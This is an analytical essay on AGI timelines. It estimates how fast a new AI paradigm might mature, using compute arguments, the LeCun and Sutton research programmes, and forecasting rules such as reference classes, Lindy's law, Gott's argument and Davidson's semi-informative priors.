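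Their disagreement about efficiency is easier to quantify. Greenblatt thinks the first system to match top experts might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and that reducing this would take a good deal of research. He used Go to estimate how quickly a system moves through the human range. He estimated that ten times as much computation raised AlphaZero by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled player to far beyond the world champion takes about 5.5 standard deviations, so he estimated that it would require 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI systems that are matching top humans more generally, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take almost 40,000 times as much computation.

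How long a 300-fold increase in chips would take depends on how many the first impressive system needs. If it needs 1,000, the increase would require 300,000 chips. OpenAI alone had several times that number in 2025, so the increase could take weeks. If the first system already needs a million chips, 300 times as many would be several times the world's entire stock. Alexander's point about existing equipment therefore supports Byrnes's view only if the method needs little compute at first. Byrnes believes that it will need extremely little, with training from scratch possible on about one gaming graphics card. Greenblatt expects people to reach each level of ability on large clusters long before anyone can do it on a gaming card. This seems to be their main disagreement, and past technologies cannot settle it because it depends on the algorithm.

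### New bottlenecks and scarce money

In the 2025 debate, titotal expected a new method to run into its own bottlenecks. Byrnes's general answer is that any obstacle serious enough to hold back superintelligence would also have kept the method from looking impressive. He could not think of one that would allow the early success and then block the remaining progress for hundreds of person-years.

Driverless cars are a counterexample to the general form of this answer. They did impressively in a desert race, but rare situations then held them back for fifteen years. Those cars could not work out how to handle new situations, and Byrnes assumes that a brain-like system could. But a system might have only part of this ability, and be brilliant at many tasks but unreliable at others, as LLMs are now.

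Data could be a new bottleneck. LLM developers could use data from the web, but a system that learns by acting needs something to act on, such as robots or simulated worlds. Robots practise in real time and break. Simulated worlds must be built and may differ from the real one. Byrnes expects developers to run so much practice in parallel that training takes a couple of weeks. That is plausible for tasks done entirely on a computer, but much less so for learning to run a factory.

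Bouchard's point about money concerns an earlier stage. She cited Richard Sutton's remark that basic AI research is hard to fund, and thought that funding was easier for him to get because he is famous and especially scarce for people with unusual ideas. People on the other side partly agree with her. Alexander expects the big companies to avoid unproven paradigms, and Byrnes expects new methods to struggle for attention while LLMs can do more. Investors have plenty of money for AI in general. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts hundreds of start-ups that have each raised at least 100 million dollars, but hardly any of that money goes to a lone author with one unusual paper.

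Lack of money prolongs the period when a paradigm is obscure, so it is a reason to expect a long time to maturity, counting from the first paper. It has little effect on the time counted from the last paper of that period, because investors would rush in once the results were clear.

### LeCun's and Sutton's schedules

Bouchard quoted timelines of at least 12 years for LeCun's plan and a 25% chance within eight years for Sutton's. These are unusual because each comes from someone with a definite programme. LeCun's 2022 paper describes a machine that plans with a "world model", which predicts the consequences of actions in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel. The Alberta Plan, which Sutton and two colleagues published the same year, sets out twelve steps towards an agent that learns continually from its own experience instead of once from a fixed collection of data.

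Both men qualified their schedules. Sutton said people should strive for 2030 while knowing they would probably fail. LeCun has told audiences to distrust anyone, himself included, who claims to have the secret of AGI and to be ten years from delivering it.

LeCun's programme has since produced results and attracted money. In 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to found a company, AMI Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026. So investors will fund an alternative to LLMs when a Turing Award winner proposes it. This fits Bouchard's view that fame makes funding easier, but it is little evidence of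 whether unknown researchers could raise money.

Sutton's progress has been more basic. In 2024 he and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *Nature* that standard deep networks gradually lose their ability to learn when trained on new material for long enough. They largely prevented this by repeatedly resetting a few of the least-used units. In 2025 Sutton presented a fuller design for the agent in the plan's last steps, but the design still depended on getting deep networks to learn continually and reliably, which is a problem from the start of the plan.

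Four years in, these programmes are consistent with the slow schedules their founders gave, though it is too early to test either date. Counting from 2022 also makes their development look shorter. Sutton published his best-known learning method in 1988 and LeCun was writing about related models in the 2000s, so counting from those papers would add decades. Byrnes objected that 2022 is instead too early a start, because the period that matters for preparation begins only when a programme looks urgent to most people, and neither does yet. He would allow two years or less from then.

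### Limits set by organisations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic system still has to decide who is responsible for the system's mistakes, retrain its staff and rearrange their work.

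This position concerns diffusion, so it is compatible with almost any view of maturation time. Alexander could be right that companies would scale up a new method quickly, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could also be right that its effects would arrive slowly. Their argument is therefore not evidence that the next paradigm will mature slowly, and a fast route to AGI would not prove that the economy will change just as fast.

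Their view could be wrong if organisations did not need to adapt to the new system. Byrnes expects an AGI that could found and run a company without human help. Such a system could compete with slow firms even if they never changed. It would still need customers, permits and access to equipment that other people own.

### AI systems that do AI research

People did the research behind every earlier paradigm. If AI systems did most of the research for the next one, the same amount of work could take far fewer years, and past durations would be a poor guide even for methods that closely resembled the old ones.

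How much AI speeds this up depends on how much of the time goes into thinking and programming. Suppose a method takes seven years to mature, with four spent on thinking and programming and three on waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the total is 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 years. If that work took no time at all, the total would be three years. To get much below that, researchers would have to choose experiments better so that they needed fewer. With half as many, the total would be 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9 years.

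Computing power would strongly affect how fast a new paradigm matured, because AI systems doing research use the same chips as their experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If AI systems produced ten times as many ideas but the number of chips stayed the same, each idea would get a tenth as much computing power. This would hinder a method that worked at small scale much less than one whose merits appeared only in huge models.

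There is good evidence from 2026 that AI is speeding up research on LLMs. Public models can now complete some checkable tasks that take an expert more than a day, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though part of that gain may come from more chips and staff. If a new method also developed twice as fast, the average of 17 years that software technologies took to mature in Redwine and Riddle's study would fall to 8.5, and Byrnes's seven years would fall to 3.5.

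In 2025 Byrnes expected LLMs to remain research tools, like PyTorch or a search engine. Models that can finish a day's expert work by themselves don't fit that description well, at least where a computer can check the results.

On the other side, OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take a person several hours, and METR found that models did badly at work that needs judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

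Developing a new paradigm involves both kinds of work. Agents can already help to write a fast kernel, because a computer can time it and compare its output with that of a slower version. Deciding whether to spend another year on a method that performs worse than an LLM requires judgement, and the answer may not be clear for several years. So AI probably shortens the later, more measurable stages first, which would shrink Byrnes's interval more than Bouchard's. Researchers could test this by giving agents a neglected method, such as capsule networks, and seeing how far they could improve it without being told which changes to try.

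## Turning past cases into probabilities

In the 2025 debate, neither Byrnes nor Bouchard calculated the chance that a new paradigm would reach AGI within seven years. Forecasters have several rules for calculating such probabilities. Reference-class forecasting needs a list of similar past cases, Lindy's law needs only the age of the present situation, and Laplace's rule needs a count of past failures.

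### Forecasting from similar projects

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, argued that experts pay too much attention to the details of the case in front of them and too little to how similar cases turned out. They proposed a five-step correction, which they illustrated with a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new book:

1. Choose a reference class, such as other books on the same topic.
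2. Find out how the class did. Suppose its books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new book, say 12,000 copies.
4. Judge how predictable sales are. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell more 80% of the time, the score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Pure guessing would score 0 and perfect foresight 1.
5. Move the estimate towards the average by that much, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

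A publisher with no ability to predict sales should forecast the class average, 4,000 copies, for every book. Forecasters of new AI methods also have little record of success, so by this logic they should stay close to the average for their class. But Kahneman and Tversky thought some forecasts had few comparable past cases to draw on, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia. They saw much the same problem in forecasting how long a novel product takes to reach the market, because such products differ too much from each other.

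In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells how Kahneman saw the problem in his own work. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result. The expert's answer was so useful partly because he included the teams that gave up, while most histories of technology leave out such failures.

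Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, applied the method to transport. Building costs had exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. He calculated from 172 completed road projects that planners should add 15% to a budget to have an even chance of staying within it, and 32% to have an 80% chance. The British government began requiring such additions in 2004. The promoters of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh had budgeted about £320 million, including a reserve. Reviewers using Flyvbjerg's figures estimated that the project would need £357 million to have an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million to have an 80% chance.

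*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly favourable results, including more accurate forecasts for 420 buildings in Turkey. But Iceland's road planners already forecast well enough not to need it, and a long study of a large Danish public project found no improvement. In one comparison, the method outperformed other methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Nearly all the evidence comes from construction and engineering.

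Inventions lack most of what makes the method work for roads. Road planners have a design and a budget, and they use the reference class to see how far such budgets are usually wrong. Nobody has a budget for something that hasn't been invented, so there is no estimate to correct. Planners can also draw on hundreds of past roads with clear opening dates. Flyvbjerg recommends the method most strongly for projects that are new to an organisation but use familiar technology, and he accepts that a reference class is harder to find when the technology itself is new. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, and Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to compare fusion with equally novel and complex projects in any industry.

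### Lindy's law

Forecasters without a usable class sometimes fall back on Lindy's law, which holds that a situation will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Scott Alexander used it in Astral Codex Ten to estimate the wait for a successor to LLMs. The most common derivation assumes that we are looking at the situation at a random moment in its life:

1. Let *a* be the situation's age and *T* its total length, which we do not know. The share of its life that has passed is *a*/*T*.
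2. If the moment is random, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
3. The situation ends within *t* more years if *T* is at most *a* + *t*, which means that the share already past is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*).
4. The chance of that is 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*).

Setting the chance to one half gives *t* = *a*, so the median wait equals the age. Setting it to one quarter gives *t* = *a*/3.

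Alexander dates LLMs and the transformer to 2017, nine years before he wrote, and modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years before. For another advance as big as the transformer, the formula gives a 25% chance within 3 years, 50% within 9 and 75% within 27. For one as big as deep learning, the corresponding times are 5.3, 16 and 48 years. Alexander's figures for the 25% chance, three and five years, are correct apart from rounding. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he applies the law to the rapid progress of AI, which he treats as seven years old, and correctly calculates a 22% chance that it will end within two years, since 2/(7 + 2) ≈ 22%.

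Alexander justifies the law with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt much sooner. Alexander recommends the law only when someone knows this little about the subject.

Reading "about as long again" as the mean wait instead of the median can change the result a good deal, and people who cite Lindy's law rarely mention which they mean. In the version above it has to be the median, because very long waits are common enough to make the mean infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, instead assumes that the *expected* remaining life is proportional to the present age. If the expected remaining life equals the present age, the chance of an end within *t* years becomes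 1 − (*a*/(*a* + *t*))². With *a* = 9, the median wait falls from 9 years to 3.7, and the 25% point falls from 3 years to 1.4.

### Gott's argument and its critics

The random-moment argument comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that his visit had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. If it did, the Wall would last for between a third of its age and three times its age, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. The Wall fell twenty years later. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he used the same reasoning to estimate how long the human species will last.

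Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, replied that the rule gives absurd answers whenever we know something about the subject. For example, it gives a woman on her 50th birthday an even chance of living past 100. It also fails for a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has lasted.

Caves also offered Gott a bet on six dogs, all more than ten years old, that belonged to people in Caves's department. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. The bet was $1,000 per dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and none of the dogs lived that long.

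The mathematical objection to Gott's argument is that it works only for somebody who does not know the age. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains this with diagrams. About half of all dogs alive today are in the first half of their lives. But once we learn that a dog is twelve, the chance that it is in the first half of its life depends on how many twelve-year-old dogs reach 24, and we can't infer that from having visited at a random time. We need a prior, which is a view formed beforehand of how likely each total length is. Gott's formula follows only if the prior probability of a total length *T* is proportional to 1/*T*². With this prior, the chance of lasting at least *a* years is proportional to 1/*a*, so the chance of lasting *t* more years after reaching *a* is *a*/(*a* + *t*).

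In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a test on the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993. His 95% range was correct for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided. That is impressive, but it measures accuracy across a group of leaders picked without regard to how long they had served. The rule could be too pessimistic about some leaders and too optimistic about others and still be right overall. The test therefore doesn't show how well the rule works for someone forecasting the next AI paradigm, who has a single case and already knows its age.

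Philosophers have judged Gott's reasoning less harshly. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), Monton and Roush called it self-refuting, but by 2005 Monton had decided that it was mostly right when no other information was available. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2005), Kierland and Monton defended the more modest idea that an older process is, in many circumstances, likely to last longer. Caves himself considers Gott's rule the best choice for something with no identifiable timescale.

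AI research does have timescales. A new chip takes two or three years to develop, and a doctoral student may spend five years on one idea. Alexander's own list of landmarks has gaps of 7, 5 and 2 years after 2010, although he doesn't consider the advances equally important. The amount of research also matters. If the next three years will contain as much research as the past nine, Lindy's law applied to research effort gives an even chance within three years instead of nine. Alexander accepts that good ideas may get harder to find, but he expects the growing number of researchers to outweigh this. He therefore treats the law's estimate as an upper limit on the wait.

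A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gives another reason to expect a shorter wait. The number of people wondering when AGI will arrive probably peaks shortly before it does, so someone who wonders is probably doing so late in its development. This argument is reasonable but hard to rely on, because interest in AI also surged during the expert-systems boom of the 1980s.

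### Laplace's rule and Davidson's estimate

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the daily chance is fixed but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. His answer was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

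In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson applied the rule to AGI. Researchers had been trying since 1956, so by the end of 2020 they had failed for 64 years. The rule puts the chance of failing again at 65/66 for 2021, 66/67 for 2022, and so on. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, these fractions multiply to 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by then.

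After *n* years without success, Laplace's rule gives a chance of *t*/(*n* + 1 + *t*) of success within the next *t* years. This is Lindy's law with one year added to the age, so agreement between the two rules is no extra evidence for either.

Davidson used Laplace's rule mainly to show what was wrong with it. It implies that researchers in 1956 should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaced it with a family of rules that have four adjustable inputs:

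- **The first-trial probability** is the chance of success in the first year, before anyone has failed.
- **The number of virtual successes** controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.
- **The start time** is when serious work on AGI began, usually 1956.
- **The definition of a trial** can be a calendar year, a given percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, or a given percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems.

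He chose the first-trial probability by considering reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. He favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*X*, the chance of AGI in the next *t* years is *t*/(*n* + *X* − 1 + *t*). For *X* = 300, that is 16/(64 + 299 + 16) = 4.2%. Setting *X* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

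The table shows how much Davidson's results for AGI by 2036 depend on the inputs.

| Definition of a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The lower rows have higher figures because Davidson expected research and computing power to grow quickly, which would fit many trials into a few years. He combined the rules using weights he chose by intuition, and allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. His central estimates of the chance of AGI were 8% by 2036 (with plausible values from 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100.

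In these 2021 figures, Davidson estimated what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much work and computing power had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. Updating his central calendar-year rule to the end of 2026 gives a probability of 10/(70 + 299 + 10), or 2.6%, for AGI by 2036. The estimate has fallen because it includes six more years without AGI and leaves fewer years until 2036. By design, the rule ignores the progress of language models during those six years, from GPT-3 to models that can complete some tasks that take an expert more than a day. Davidson meant his result as a starting point for people to revise with such evidence.

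Later discussion has focused on the model's assumptions. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the basic version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A comment on the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objects that no event in the history of AI was a "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson's report had already answered the complaint about trials by arguing that they need not be real, because each set of inputs just describes a spread of beliefs about how much effort AGI will take. The figure of 1 in 300 is still a judgement, though. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues for a very wide spread of dates rather than an early or late one, which fits a model whose answer can change more than tenfold depending on which reasonable inputs are used.

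The model is still useful for checking extreme forecasts. Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below 0.1%. Applied at the end of 2025, the calendar-year rule gives a chance that low only if the first-trial probability is below about 1 in 6,900. Davidson found anything under 1 in 3,000 hard to justify. Bouchard could reply that her definition of AGI is stricter and that she has specific evidence against LLMs, but nearly all of her confidence would have to rest on that evidence. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time.

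### A combined calculation

Lindy's law estimates only *W*, the wait for the key idea, so a forecaster still has to add *M*, the maturation time. Suppose the window is ten years, the last comparable idea is nine years old, and maturation takes a fixed *m* years. The idea then has to appear within the first 10 − *m* years, and Lindy's law gives the chance of that as

(10 − *m*)/(9 + 10 − *m*) = (10 − *m*)/(19 − *m*)

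If *m* is 7, the idea has to appear within three years, and the chance is 3/12 = 25%.

The right idea may already exist. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it does and starts to mature now. With *m* = 7, it would be ready in time, so the total probability is 30% + 70% × 25% = 47.5%.

| Maturation time | Chance within ten years if the idea is still to come | With a 30% chance that it already exists |
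|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 47% | 63% |
| 5 years | 36% | 55% |
| 7 years | 25% | 47.5% |
| 17 years | 0% | 0% |

All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the 30%. If it were 10%, the total for seven years would be 32.5%, and if it were 60%, the total would be 70%. If AI systems halved the seven years to three and a half, the total would rise from 47.5% to 59%.

The zero in the last row results from treating *m* as fixed. The software technologies that averaged 17 years varied widely, and a forecaster should allow for a similar spread. If 2, 5, 7 and 17 years were equally likely, the overall probability would be the average of the last column, 41%.

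These are also the chances that a paradigm as important as the transformer will mature, and such a paradigm may not be enough for AGI. If only half of such paradigms were enough, a 47.5% chance of a mature paradigm would mean about a 24% chance of AGI.

### The reference class problem

The calculation depends on what counts as a comparable idea. The table uses a maturation time of seven years throughout and changes only the starting event for Lindy's law.

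| Last comparable event | Age in 2026 | Chance of the idea within three years | Total, with a 30% chance that it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 72% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 47.5% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 41% |
| Start of AI research, 1956 | 70 | 4% | 33% |

A forecaster can defend any row. One who agrees with ARC Prize that reasoning systems were an advance on a par with LLMs would use the first row, while one who thinks no idea so far has been of the kind AGI needs would use the last.

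Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is best known as an objection to frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects other accounts of probability, including versions of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. So a forecaster who calls 47.5% a personal opinion still faces the problem, because the opinion depends on which past cases seem relevant.

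*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who predicts many cases at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. A transport ministry that approves hundreds of roads can check whether 80% of them stay within their adjusted budgets and change its reference classes if they don't. A forecast for the next AI paradigm can't be checked this way because it covers only one case.

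The choice of class has an equally large effect on *M*. The estimate is 17 years based on software technologies, seven based on Hadoop, and two based on EC2. Based on the AI methods, it is about three years from a convincing demonstration but 15 or more from the first idea. If *a* = 9 and the first idea has yet to appear, these estimates give probabilities from zero to 47%.

Some of the combinations are mistakes, however, because *W* has to end where *M* begins. The nine years since the transformer are counted from its first paper, so they measure the wait for another first paper, and the maturation time must also start at a first paper. The transformer took about five years from first paper to ChatGPT, which gives 5/(9 + 5) = 36%. Someone who prefers the three years from demonstration to product should count the wait from the last comparable demonstration. If that was GPT-3 in 2020, the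 chance is 7/(6 + 7) = 54%. This check removes some of the disagreement but leaves a choice between the transformer's five years and the much longer median for AI methods in general.

### Choosing a class by its causes

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse separated two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are similarities between the two things, such as the similarity between echoes in sound and reflections in light. Vertical relations connect the features within each thing, as when sound waves bounce off a wall and produce an echo. In her view, similarities support a prediction only if they are causally connected to the feature we want to predict and the two things don't differ in an essential part of the cause.

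Paul Bartha developed a related test in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). Someone arguing from an analogy must first state how the known similarities are connected to the predicted feature in the original case. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference that would break it. A long list of similarities is not enough to pass this test. For example, big data and AI both involve huge datasets, clusters of computers and a lot of hype, but none of these explains why Hadoop took seven years.

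Applied to the possible classes, the test gives a different answer for each stage of maturation:

- **Infrastructure.** The developers of Hadoop and EC2 knew that their designs could work, which is a critical difference from the research stage of a new AI method. It matters much less once the method works and a company has to turn it into a reliable service.
- **Software technologies.** Firms adopting a new kind of AI would face many of the same obstacles, so the analogy is reasonable for adoption. It is weaker for research, because most of the causes in the 1985 study concern adoption.
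- **AI methods.** This class is the best match for research, because a new method would probably also have to wait for further ideas and perhaps new data. If the method suits today's chips, a forecaster should subtract the years that earlier methods spent waiting for faster computers.

A forecaster can therefore estimate the length of each stage from past cases that share its causes. For example, the transformer took three years to go from its first paper to GPT-3, and EC2 took two years to go from public trial to guaranteed service. Together they suggest *m* = 5, for which the combined calculation gives 36%, or 55% if there is a 30% chance that the idea already exists. Three years is at the fast end for AI methods, while diffusion models took five to reach the same stage.

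The test also supports Bouchard's distinction between containers and PyTorch, because the reason Docker is useful would apply to almost any successor, while the reason PyTorch is useful would apply only to one with similar mathematics.

Nobody can fully check the causes for a method that does not exist yet, so the choice of reference class has to be conditional. If the successor is another neural network that runs well on today's chips, recent AI methods are the natural class. If it needs a new kind of chip, energy technologies, which matured much more slowly, become relevant.
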